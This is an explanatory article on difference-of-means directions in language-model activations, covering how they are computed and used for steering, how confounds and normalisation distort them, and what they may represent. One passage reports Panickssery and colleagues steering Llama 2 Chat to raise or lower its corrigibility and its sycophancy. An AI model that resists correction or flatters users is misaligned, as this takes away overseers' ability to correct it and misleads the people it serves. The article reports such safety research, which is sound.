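# Difference-of-means directions: what a contrast between two sets of inputs finds in a neural network

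## What a difference-of-means direction is

A difference-of-means direction is a vector used to locate a concept in a neural network's internal activity. To compute it, researchers run the network on two sets of inputs, such as positive and negative film reviews, average its internal numbers over each set, and subtract one average from the other. The vector points from the network's typical state on one set to its typical state on the other. Researchers have used such vectors to study truth, refusal, personality and sentiment in language models, and to change what the models write. Computing one requires no training and no labels beyond the division of the inputs into two sets.

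### Activations as vectors

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer assigns each token a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes it through a series of blocks, usually called layers. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 of them. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes the numbers at each token separately. Both parts add their output to the numbers already there, so at any depth a token's numbers are the sum of its embedding and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for each possible next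 token.

An activation is the vector of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one token position for a given input. In the residual stream, this vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. There is no reason to expect a single entry to mean anything by itself because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, and the model's weights to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for a concept in the residual stream as a direction, which is a particular combination of all the entries.

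The dot product and cosine similarity are two ways to compare vectors. The dot product multiplies matching entries and sums the results, so (3, 1) · (4, 2) = 12 + 2 = 14. It depends on both the lengths of the vectors and the angle between them. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a space of many hundreds of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

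### The procedure on film reviews

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) applied the method to movie reviews in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They began with a template in which the reviewer uses one adjective and one verb to give an opinion of a movie. They filled it from a fixed pool of 85 adjectives and 8 verbs, using words such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" for positive reviews and "horrible" and "hated" for negative ones. Two inputs that differ in one intended respect, such as a positive and a negative version of this review, are a contrast pair. All the positive and negative inputs together are the contrast set.

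The next choice is where to take the activation. Tigges and colleagues took it at the adjective. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the activation there cannot reflect the later verb, and they kept the activations at the verbs for testing. Other researchers take the activation at the last token of the text, or average over all its tokens. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions instead of reviews, mainly from an existing evaluation dataset of the AI company Anthropic. They ended each question with the letter of either the answer that shows a certain behaviour or the opposite answer, and took the activation at that letter.

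The method doesn't determine which layer to use, so researchers usually compute one direction per layer and keep the layer that does best on some test. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and found the largest effect on the model's answers at layer 13 and its neighbours. When Tigges and colleagues applied the directions they had computed from the template to real review sentences, layers near the middle of the model tended to work best.

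What remains is arithmetic. The researcher runs the network on every input, records the activation at the chosen layer and position, averages over the positive inputs, averages over the negative inputs, and subtracts. Write P for the positive set, N for the negative set, |P| and |N| for their sizes, and a(x) for the activation on input x. The difference-of-means direction d is then

d = (1/|P|) Σ a(p) − (1/|N|) Σ a(n),

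where the first sum runs over all p in P and the second over all n in N. Swapping the two sets reverses the sign of d and changes nothing else. Some researchers keep the length of d, and others rescale it to length 1 because they care only where it points.

Many papers describe a different order of operations: subtract within each pair first, then average the differences. With n pairs, each counted once, the two procedures give the same vector, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms:

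(1/n) Σ [a(pᵢ) − a(nᵢ)] = (1/n) Σ a(pᵢ) − (1/n) Σ a(nᵢ).

Suppose each activation has two entries. The positive reviews give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2), and the negative reviews give (1, 2) and (1, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference of the means is (3, 1). Subtracting pair by pair gives (2, −1) and (4, 3), whose mean is also (3, 1). Swapping the negative reviews between pairs gives (2, 1) and (4, 1), with the same mean. So once the texts exist, how a researcher pairs them doesn't affect the vector. Pairing matters when researchers write the texts, because it keeps the sentence frame and subject alike on both sides. The equality requires equal weights. If one positive review appears in three pairs, each with a different negative review, the average over pairs counts it three times and can differ from the difference between the averages of the distinct reviews.

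Subtracting averages is one of several ways to get a direction from a contrast set. Tigges and colleagues compared the mean difference with four other directions, using the same adjectives in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Its cosine was 0.991 with the direction of a logistic regression, a classifier that learns to separate the two sets; 0.946 with the first principal component, the line along which the activations vary most; 0.869 with a direction optimised to change the model's output; and 0.005 with a random direction. They concluded that the methods all find noisy approximations of a single direction. Because every method used the same adjectives, the close agreement is evidence that this contrast set has one dominant line of difference, and a different contrast set might have another.

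### Reading and steering

Researchers use a direction in two ways. One is to read with it, which they do by projecting a new activation onto it, taking the dot product with d and dividing by the length of d. The result is a single number, the activation's position along the direction. In the example above, d = (3, 1) has length √10, or about 3.16. The mean of the positive reviews projects to about 4.4 and the mean of the negative ones to about 1.3. The midpoint between these values, about 2.8, is a more sensible dividing line than zero. A new review with activation (4, 0) projects to about 3.8, so it falls on the positive side.

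Tigges and colleagues call this number the sentiment activation and tested it on ordinary web text, which is very different from their template. They asked GPT-4 to judge the sentiment in context of the tokens with the highest and lowest 0.1% of projections. Classifying tokens by their projection on the mean-difference direction matched GPT-4's labels 80% of the time. Most tokens in the middle of the range were neutral. Tigges and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels only briefly by hand, so the exact percentage may be off. A second test used negated phrases such as "You never fail", where "fail" is negative on its own but positive in context. In 89% of 27 such examples, the projection on the mean-difference direction flipped between the first and tenth layers, which a list of good and bad words could not have produced.

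Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the network runs, to change its output. At the chosen layer, each activation a becomes a + c·d, where the researcher sets the coefficient c, and later layers compute from the altered vector. In the example, setting c = 1 moves the mean of the negative reviews from (1, 1) to (4, 2), the mean of the positive ones. A negative c moves activations in the opposite direction. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of an enthusiastic review and added increasingly negative multiples of a sentiment direction at the first layer. The continuations became steadily more hostile to the film and stayed largely coherent.

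Panickssery and colleagues measured the size of such effects on behaviours that matter for AI safety. They added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt and recorded the probability that Llama 2 Chat gave to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 test questions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the probability for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification, was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a coefficient of 1 and 0.45 with a coefficient of −1. For sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, the probabilities were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector slightly lowered the probability it was meant to raise. Larger coefficients degraded the quality of the text, so Panickssery and colleagues kept to a narrow range.

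### Where the method came from

The idea that subtraction can isolate a relation is older than transformers. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that with the word vectors a language model had learned, King − Man + Woman gives a vector very close to Queen. Their method correctly answered almost 40% of their questions about grammatical analogies. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, used the same arithmetic to get from "biggest" − "big" + "small" to "smallest", though they excluded the words in the question from the search for the nearest match. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used sets of examples instead of single words. To define a concept such as "striped" for an image classifier, they trained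 a linear classifier to separate the activations for striped pictures from those for random ones. They called the vector perpendicular to its boundary a concept activation vector. This vector is not a difference of means, but it is also a single direction derived from two sets of examples. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced Activation Addition, which subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another, such as "Love" minus "Hate", and adds the result back at a chosen layer as the model writes. Later that year, Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs instead of using just one, to reduce noise, and called the result Contrastive Activation Addition.

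The models in those papers are now old, but the method is still in use. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, computed a sentiment direction in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models from matched positive and negative accounts of the same everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. They wrote up 221 events in eight styles, from formal to child-friendly, which made 3,536 texts. They then summed the differences over the pairs from 155 of the events and rescaled the sum to length 1. To check the direction, they averaged the differences for events not used to compute it. The median cosine between these averages and the original direction was between 0.953 and 0.975, depending on the model, the set of styles and the way of pooling the tokens.

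The direction described only a small part of what changed in the network when a single review turned from good to bad. It accounted for 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical pair's difference, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.55. After Du and colleagues removed the component along the direction, 83% to 91% of the original length remained. The average can still be very stable, because averaging shrinks whatever varies from pair to pair and keeps what the pairs share. The remainder was not all noise, since it still carried information about the tone of the text and its intended reader.

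### A vector for every contrast

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a mathematical reason why the mean difference works well for steering. Of all the vectors v that could be added to every negative activation a(n), the mean difference gives the smallest average squared distance to the positive partners a(p). This average, of ‖a(p) − a(n) − v‖² over the pairs, is the sum of two parts. The first is the spread of the pair differences around their mean, which does not depend on v, and the second is the squared distance between v and that mean, which is zero when v equals the mean. In their tests on Llama-7B-Chat, the mean difference also gave higher accuracy than the three rival methods on all seven behaviours.

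The proof assumes only that the two averages exist, so it also holds for pairs that have nothing to do with any concept. Suppose a researcher divides film reviews into two sets by tossing a coin. The two averages will almost certainly differ a little, so subtracting them gives a vector. Once she has rescaled it to length 1, its length no longer shows how small the difference was, and she can project activations onto it and steer with it like any other direction. Kim and colleagues noticed that with their classifiers, too, a random set of images "will still produce a CAV" (concept activation vector). To guard against this, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random counterexamples, and kept a concept only if its measured influence on the classifier's predictions was consistent.

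Repeating the subtraction on new samples helps rule out differences that arose by chance in sampling. It does not show which property made the two sets differ, because an unintended difference between them will recur as reliably as the intended one. It also does not show whether the direction is one variable that the network stores, a mixture of several, or only a description of how the two chosen conditions differ. The subtraction always returns a vector, so getting one does not by itself settle either question.

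## What subtraction keeps and what it cancels

Any two sets of inputs yield a difference-of-means vector, so researchers need an assumption about what activations are made of to work out what the vector contains. The usual assumption is that an activation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each property of the input. Under this assumption, they can determine exactly what the vector contains and when a property cancels out.

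### Activations as sums

Write the activation on input x as

a(x) = b + s₁(x)·f₁ + s₂(x)·f₂ + … + e(x).

Here b is a vector that is the same for every input. Each f is the fixed direction of one feature, and its coefficient s(x) is that feature's strength on input x. The remainder is e(x), which we assume is noise that averages to zero. For a film review, f₁ might be the direction for sentiment, f₂ for the film's genre and f₃ for the formality of the writing.

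Neuroscientists use the same equation for brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) write a recording from many sensors as a sum of hidden signals, each multiplied by the pattern in which it reaches the sensors, plus noise. This sum has a physical basis for scalp recordings, because electrical sources in the brain mix linearly at the electrodes. A transformer's residual stream is also a running sum, so the equation is a natural one to try there, but what each layer adds may not split neatly into one term per property.

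Now average over the positive set P. The constant stays b, and each feature contributes its average strength in P times its direction. The same holds for the negative set N. Subtracting one average from the other gives

d = Σₖ [average of sₖ over P − average of sₖ over N]·fₖ + [average of e over P − average of e over N].

Subtraction cancels the constant, and the noise term shrinks as the sets grow. The remaining term is a sum over all the features, each weighted by the difference in its average strength between the two sets.

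A feature cancels when its average strength is the same in both sets, even if it is strong or differs within individual pairs. The language of the text, the chat format and the fact that the text is a review can all contribute heavily to every activation and still cancel. This is why such a simple method works. But the difference keeps every feature whose average strength differs between the sets, in proportion to the gap, whether or not it is the concept the researcher had in mind.

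Some of those features are consequences of the concept itself. Suppose that an early layer represents a review as hostile, and that this causes later layers to add a feature that makes words of complaint more likely. In those later layers, the complaint feature differs between the two sets because sentiment differs. If one unit of hostility produces half a unit of complaint, the difference-of-means vector there is f(hostility) + 0.5·f(complaint). When the two features are orthogonal and have length 1, its cosine with the hostility direction is about 0.89. Matching the texts more closely won't raise the cosine, because even reviews that differ only in sentiment will also differ in the internal consequences of sentiment. Taking the activation at an earlier layer may help, if the concept is already represented there and its consequences are not.

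Cancellation can also hide real differences. Suppose a feature has strength 0 on every negative input, +2 on half the positives and −2 on the other half. Its average is 0 on both sides, so it contributes nothing to d, even though its magnitude alone would separate the two sets perfectly. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, study conceptors, which can detect such differences. A conceptor is a filter that researchers fit to a whole cloud of activations rather than to its average, so it can keep several directions at once. The paper splits a conceptor for two opposing sets into three parts: the average of the filters for the two sets, a part due to the gap between their means, and a part due to the different shapes of the two clouds. The last part can involve several directions even when the means coincide. In tests on five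 language models, both the mean part and the shape part helped to reconstruct contrasts from groups of texts left out of the fitting. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues warn that the extra directions may also reflect topic or wording, so they are not necessarily features of the concept.

### A concept and a topic

A difference-of-means direction can align more closely with an unrelated topic than with the concept it was meant to capture. Suppose the concept's direction is (1, 0) and the topic's is (0, 1). The average strength of the concept is 1 higher in the positive set than in the negative set. The topic has strength 5 wherever it occurs, and it occurs in 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. Its average strength is therefore 0.8 × 5 = 4 in the positives and 0.2 × 5 = 1 in the negatives, a gap of 3. The difference-of-means direction is (1, 3), which has a cosine of 1/√10, or about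 0.32, with the concept and about 0.95 with the topic. Steering with this vector adds three units of topic for every unit of concept.

The harm from a confound, meaning an unintended property that also differs between the two sets, depends on how strongly the network represents it as well as on how unevenly the researcher has spread it. If the topic had strength 1 instead of 5, the same imbalance of 80% to 20% would produce a gap of 0.6, a vector of (1, 0.6) and a cosine of 0.86. The researcher can count the topics in her texts, but she usually doesn't know how strongly the network represents them. Many faint differences can also do as much harm as a large one. A hundred orthogonal features with a gap of 0.1 each add up to a vector of length 1, which lowers the cosine to 0.71 even though each feature has little effect alone.

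If both members of every pair are about the same topic, the topic cancels within each pair, so the vector is (1, 0) and the cosine is 1. The topic also cancels in the mean difference if it appears in the same proportion of inputs on both sides, such as 80%. Im and Li describe the ideal case, in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus one constant vector v*. The mean difference then recovers v* exactly. Another method, which takes the direction along which the pair differences vary most, gives no direction in this case because the differences do not vary. But v* includes everything that changes when the text changes, including any consequences of that change, so it may not be a single feature.

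Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately skewed the topics in their data to test the effect in real models. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and grouped its instructions into five topics. One version of the data kept the natural mix of topics, while in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. For each concept they computed a variant of the difference of means, the concept's average minus the average of all the class averages. With the skewed data, this vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and the benchmark score of the steered text fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the vector's component along the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so that component was evidently what had lowered it.

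That repair needs a list of the topics. Xenos and colleagues also propose one that needs no such list, which projects the vector onto directions along which the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. This lowered the cosine with the topic to 0.071 and brought the score to 0.543. However, it needs labelled examples of other concepts, which a researcher with only two sets does not have.

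### Where the sum breaks down

Everything so far assumes that the concepts' contributions add up independently, which may not be true. Take two yes-or-no concepts, A and B, and suppose that a network places inputs with neither at (0, 0), inputs with only A at (1, 0), inputs with only B at (0, 1) and inputs with both at (3, 3). One straight line separates A from not-A without error, and another does the same for B. But A has no single direction, because adding it moves the activation by (1, 0) when B is absent and by (3, 2) when B is present. The difference of means is (1, 0) if no input in the contrast set has B, (2, 1) if half the inputs on each side have it, and (3, 2) if they all do. The direction therefore depends on how common B is, even though B is balanced across the two sides in all three cases. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding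 Models* (2026) gives further cases in which a model classifies every concept perfectly although its representation is not a sum of one part per concept.

Normalisation, which is built into transformers, is another exception. Before each attention or MLP part, the network rescales the activation from the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose, as a simplification, that it divides each activation by its length. Take a matched pair with topic strength 1 on both sides, (1, 1) and (0, 1). Before rescaling, the difference is (1, 0), so the topic cancels. After rescaling, the activations are (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), and the difference is (0.71, −0.29). It now includes a negative amount of the topic, although both texts have the same topic strength. With topic strength 5, the difference after rescaling is (0.20, −0.02), so a strong topic also shrinks the concept to a fifth of its original size.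 Researchers can keep the topic out of the difference by taking activations from the residual stream before rescaling, but the later layers receive only the rescaled version.

A network may also store a quantity along a curve, in which case a difference of means describes only the step between the two conditions compared. Suppose the network represents an angle as a point on a circle, with 0° at (1, 0) and 90° at (0, 1). Subtracting the mean for 0° from the mean for 90° gives (−1, 1). Adding this vector to the point for 0° gives the point for 90°. Adding half of it gives (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle, where no input would produce an activation. Adding the full vector to the point for 90° gives (−1, 2), which is far outside the circle, when another quarter turn should have led to (−1, 0).

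In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) measured how much of a real representation the additive model covers. They used vision models, where they could control every property of the input. They drew scenes with four people and two animals and passed them through DINOv3, a pretrained image network. A linear readout recovered the twelve position coordinates well, explaining 88% of their variance on average. They then fitted the network's features as a constant plus a weighted sum of the coordinates. This explained only 18% of the variance in the features, against 2% for the same architecture with random weights. The unexplained variance may not reflect curvature or interaction, since it also includes the effects of properties that the regression left out, such as the direction each person faces. They tested only image models and leave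 language models to future work. Even so, the result shows that being able to read a property linearly from an activation is poor evidence that the activation is a sum of such properties.

Researchers can test for additivity in a language model by computing the direction separately within each topic or style. If the contributions add, the resulting vectors should agree apart from noise. In the example with A and B, they would differ by more than noise.

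### Patterns and filters

Training a linear classifier on the two sets is the most common alternative to subtracting their means. The classifier also gives a vector, its weights w, and labels an input by whether w · a exceeds a threshold. But w can point in a quite different direction from d, even when the sets differ only in the intended way.

In linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for two groups, the weights are

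w = Σ⁻¹d,

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the sets. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate around its set's own mean, and its other entries record how far pairs of coordinates rise and fall together. Suppose that there are two coordinates, that each has variance 1, and that their covariance is 0.8. Suppose also that the means of the two sets differ only in the first coordinate, so d = (1, 0). Then

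Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) · [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1],

with a semicolon between the rows, and w = (2.78, −2.22), which is proportional to (1, −0.8). The classifier puts almost as much weight on the second coordinate as on the first, although the second has the same average in both sets.

The first and second coordinates tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the concept. Subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first removes this shared noise. The gap between the two sets stays at 1, while the standard deviation within each set falls from 1 to 0.6. If the noise is normally distributed and the sets are equally large, the share of inputs on the wrong side of the midpoint drops from about 31% to about 20%. The weight on the second coordinate therefore helps separate the sets, even though the network stores no part of the concept there.

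Haufe and colleagues wrote their paper to correct this mistake in brain research. They distinguish patterns from filters. A pattern is a vector that describes how a signal shows up in the measurements, while a filter is a vector one multiplies the measurements by to extract the signal. In their simplest case, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. The pattern of the brain signal is (1, 0) because it reaches only the first sensor. The filter is (1, −1) because subtracting the second sensor's measurement removes the heartbeat. A surgeon who read the filter as a map would look for the brain function at both sensors. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes such a filter geometrically. It is perpendicular to the distracting signal's direction and scaled so that its dot product with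 the wanted signal's direction is 1. Here the heartbeat's direction is (1, 1), since it reaches both sensors equally, and (1, −1) is perpendicular to that.

A classifier's weights are a filter, and the difference of means is a pattern. Haufe and colleagues also prove that, for a single filter w, multiplying w by the covariance matrix of the data gives a vector proportional to its pattern. In the example above, Σ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points along (1, 0) again. (The theorem uses the covariance of all the data together instead of the covariance within the sets, but the direction is the same here.) The theorem assumes that the remaining noise is uncorrelated with the signal the filter extracts. The pattern describes whatever the filter picks out, so if a classifier has learned to detect the topic, the conversion returns a faithful pattern of the topic.

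The same distinction applies to neural networks. The concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues are filters, since they come from a classifier's boundary. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) argues that such vectors predict well whether a concept is present but do not point accurately in its direction, and proposes using patterns instead. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, make the same argument about truth in language models. They imagine a network that stores truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. If the unrelated feature varies independently of truth, it cancels out of the mean difference, which then points along the truth direction. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the unrelated feature to avoid interference. They recommend the correction by Σ⁻¹ only for classifying new statements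 drawn from the same source as the old ones, where the interference will be the same.

A filter also depends more than a class-mean difference does on which inputs are used. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each of its classifiers five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between these two versions was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B for the classifier weights, and 0.99 in both models for the class-mean difference.

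The two kinds of vector point in the same direction when the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, because Σ is then a multiple of the identity matrix. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) proves that after whitening, which gives the data this property, the weights of a least-squares classifier are exactly half the mean difference if the classes are of equal size. The vectors can also be close if training stops early. Im and Li show that the first step of training a classifier from zero moves its weights almost along the mean difference, and that later steps may move them away from it. So the close agreement that Tigges and colleagues found between the two vectors on film adjectives may not hold in other settings.

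The formula w = Σ⁻¹d does not describe every classifier. An activation often has more entries than the researcher has inputs. The estimated Σ then has no inverse, and some boundary separates the two sets without error. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found such a boundary for all 148 concepts it tested. When one exists, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights has no finite solution, and during training its direction approaches the perpendicular to the boundary with the widest margin between the sets. That direction depends on the few inputs nearest the boundary rather than on the averages.

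The classifier's direction, Σ⁻¹d, can be a better guide to a concept than the mean difference. In the earlier example, a topic of strength 5 occurs in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, so its variance within each set is 25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4. If the concept's variance within each set is 0.25 and the two are uncorrelated there, the mean difference is (1, 3), but Σ⁻¹d is (1/0.25, 3/4) = (4, 0.75), whose cosine with the concept is 0.98. The classifier gives the topic little weight because the topic varies so much within each set. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports similar gains on real benchmarks, where whitening often made classifiers more accurate on the groups of inputs that a misleading cue hurts most. The paper notes that whitening assumes the misleading feature is the one with the large variance. Whitening also fails when the confound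 follows the labels closely. With the topic in 99% of positives and 1% of negatives, the mean difference is (1, 4.9) and the corrected vector is about (4, 19.8). Both have a cosine of 0.20 with the concept.

### Why the mean difference is a safe direction to push

Researchers want a steering vector that pushes the model the right way even if they have misjudged how the model uses the concept. In a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose proved that, under specific conditions, the difference of means is the best choice for the worst case of such a misjudgment.

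Suppose the model computes a linear score for the concept, β · a + α, and uses it. The researcher doesn't know β. Her labels may contain errors, or the model may use a concept that only overlaps with hers. Belrose assumes only that the score has a lower average loss on her labels than the best constant guess, and calls such a score admissible. The loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, must be convex and must never increase when the score moves towards the correct label. The usual losses for training classifiers satisfy both conditions.

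We first show that β · d is positive for every admissible score. If it is zero or negative, the average score on the positives is no higher than the average score on the negatives. Replacing each score by the average for its set cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both averages by the overall average then moves the positives' score up or leaves it alone, and moves the negatives' score down or leaves it alone, so again the loss cannot rise. The result is a constant guess that does at least as well as the original score, so the original score was not admissible. Conversely, any β with a positive dot product with d becomes admissible after suitable rescaling and a suitable choice of α.

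Adding a steering vector u of length 1 to an activation changes the score by β · u. If u points along d, the change is positive for every admissible score. If u has any component at right angles to d, some admissible score has a β that points so strongly against that component that adding u lowers the score. Under these assumptions, the difference of means is therefore the only direction that cannot lower the score. A researcher who knew β would do better to steer along β itself.

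In the covariance example, d was (1, 0) and the classifier's weights were proportional to (1, −0.8). If the model's own score has β = (1, 2), adding d raises the score by 1. Adding (1, −0.8) changes it by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which is the wrong way, even though (1, −0.8) separates the two sets better.

If an edit to erase a concept makes the two means equal, d is zero, and by the first step no linear score can beat a constant guess. A follow-up post by EleutherAI derives a result for concept erasure similar to the one for steering.

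The guarantee is more limited than the word "optimal" may suggest. It covers only linear scores, and later layers may use the concept nonlinearly. It guarantees the sign of the change but no minimum size, because an admissible β can be arbitrarily short. It also doesn't limit what else the push changes. In the example with the confound, d was (1, 3), so adding it raises a concept-only score by 1 and a topic-only score by 3. Both increases count as successes under the theorem, because each score, suitably scaled, predicts the labels better than a constant does.

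## Stored feature, mixture or relation: what each reading claims

A direction can mostly reflect topic even if it is safe to push activations along it. Whether a researcher may call it "the sentiment direction" depends on what she means. On the feature reading, the network stores sentiment as a single variable along that direction. On the mixture reading, sentiment is one of several stored variables that add up to the vector. On the relational reading, the vector describes how the activations on two chosen sets of reviews differ, and it need not match anything the network stores. A successful contrast is compatible with all three readings, but they imply different results when she changes the comparison.

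### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries information, from its content, what that state stands for. In a mercury thermometer, the height of the column is the vehicle and the temperature is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. Sometimes it means a neuron or a direction in activation space, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment.

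To build a contrast set, the researcher sorts texts by the content they express. She then subtracts one group's mean activation from the other's to get a candidate vehicle for that content. When she calls the result "the sentiment direction", she applies her label for the texts to the vector. But the network may spread the information over several variables, in which case the label has no single vehicle to name. Or there may be a single vehicle whose content is slightly different, such as hostile wording rather than a low opinion of the film. Some philosophers are realists about vehicles but think content depends partly on what is useful to the investigator. Frances Egan defends such a view in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), though Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call its two commitments "uneasy bedfellows".

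The word "feature" has several meanings, even when it refers to something inside the network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four from interpretability research: a single neuron, a direction, an element of the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns, and a node in a circuit. (A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a model trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions with non-negative weights.) Researchers in the neighbouring field of causal representation learning look instead for the hidden causes that generated the data. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of a representation a feature and leave it to experiments to determine whether the subspace means anything. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, define a feature as a function of the input, such as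 whether a sentence contains a given phrase.

Every difference-of-means vector marks out a feature under the subspace definition, even if a coin toss decided which inputs went into each set, while no vector is a feature under the definition of Lampinen and colleagues. The feature reading needs a stricter sense, in which a feature is a variable that the network writes and uses. Use has to be part of this definition because a classifier can find information in the activations that the network barely uses. Joshi and colleagues recall that a linear classifier can identify parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, with over 97% accuracy. Yet BERT predicted words almost as well after Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that such classifiers rely on.

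### The three readings

The feature reading is most plausible as a claim that, as the researcher matches the two sets more closely and adds more pairs, the vector should approach one direction that earlier layers write and later layers read. Du and colleagues' sentiment direction was stable on new events, which fits this claim well. But an average would be just as stable if every pair added the same mixture.

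In the mixture reading, the vector is the weighted sum from the additive model, and several features differ in average strength between the two sets. The feature reading is the special case where only one feature differs. The mixture reading explains why a vector can track a concept well and still have side effects.

However, the weights in a mixture do not show how much each variable matters to the network. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to report two properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly and used each for exactly one output, but the easy property explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Plotted along their two main directions of variation, the activations formed two clusters that depended only on the easy property. So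 the largest component of a difference vector may correspond to the property that was easiest to compute.

The weak form of the relational reading is undisputed, because the vector is by construction the difference between two averages. The strong form is that the network has no fixed list of stored directions from which the difference vectors for all contrasts could be built. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) offers some philosophical support for the strong form, arguing that the capacity of such models to represent is largely global and does not break down into stable, local parts. On this view, a difference vector is real and can be useful, but the network need not store a feature along that direction.

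The readings lead to different predictions for four kinds of test:

| Test | Feature reading | Mixture reading | Relational reading, strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use another negative set that also lacks the concept | The direction stays the same, and only its length may change | The direction turns as the weights on a fixed list of variables change | The direction turns, and no fixed list explains the turns across many comparisons |
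| Decompose the vector | One component makes up nearly all of it | Several components appear, and they recur in other contrasts | The components depend on the contrast and the method |
| Compare single pairs | Their differences are multiples of one vector, plus noise | Their differences combine a few vectors in varying amounts | Their differences change with the context of the pair |
| Add or remove the vector | The concept and its consequences change wherever the network uses it | Several properties change, and separate components have separate effects | The effect is reliable near the two conditions and may fade or reverse elsewhere |

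None of these tests is decisive alone. Replacing negative set N₁ with N₂ changes the vector by the mean of N₁ minus the mean of N₂, whichever reading is right. A defender of the feature reading can always attribute the change to a confound in one of the sets. The test can count against that reading only if its defender says in advance which negative sets are well matched.

Counting components has a similar weakness, because SAEs break activations into more or fewer units depending on the experimenter's settings. Williams and colleagues discuss this effect, called feature splitting, and doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If they are right, the same vector may be one variable in a coarse description and several in a finer one, and the choice between the feature and mixture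 readings is partly a choice of how finely to describe the network.

Joshi and colleagues call a vector a "control handle" if intervening with it changes the model's behaviour. Such a vector may combine several concepts, and other vectors may work equally well. To conclude that it corresponds to an internal causal variable, they want evidence that it works on other kinds of input, affects little else and combines properly with the rest of the computation. They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

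### Cognitive subtraction

Psychologists and brain researchers have argued about the same inference for much longer. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders (1818–1889) subtracted the reaction time for one task from the reaction time for another. In an example from Phillips's course slides *Experimental Design*, people first press a button whenever they see a light, then only when the light is green, not red. The extra time in the second task is supposed to be the time needed to tell the colours apart. In a third task they press the left button for green and the right for red, and the further delay is supposed to be the time needed to choose a response.

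Brain imaging researchers adopted this logic under the name of cognitive subtraction. They scan people during a task that involves the process of interest and during a baseline task that does not, subtract the baseline image from the task image, and attribute the difference to the process. This requires pure insertion, the assumption that one can add a process to a task without changing the processes already there. A difference of means needs the same assumption to isolate a concept. For example, making a review positive must add the sentiment variable without changing how the network handles everything else.

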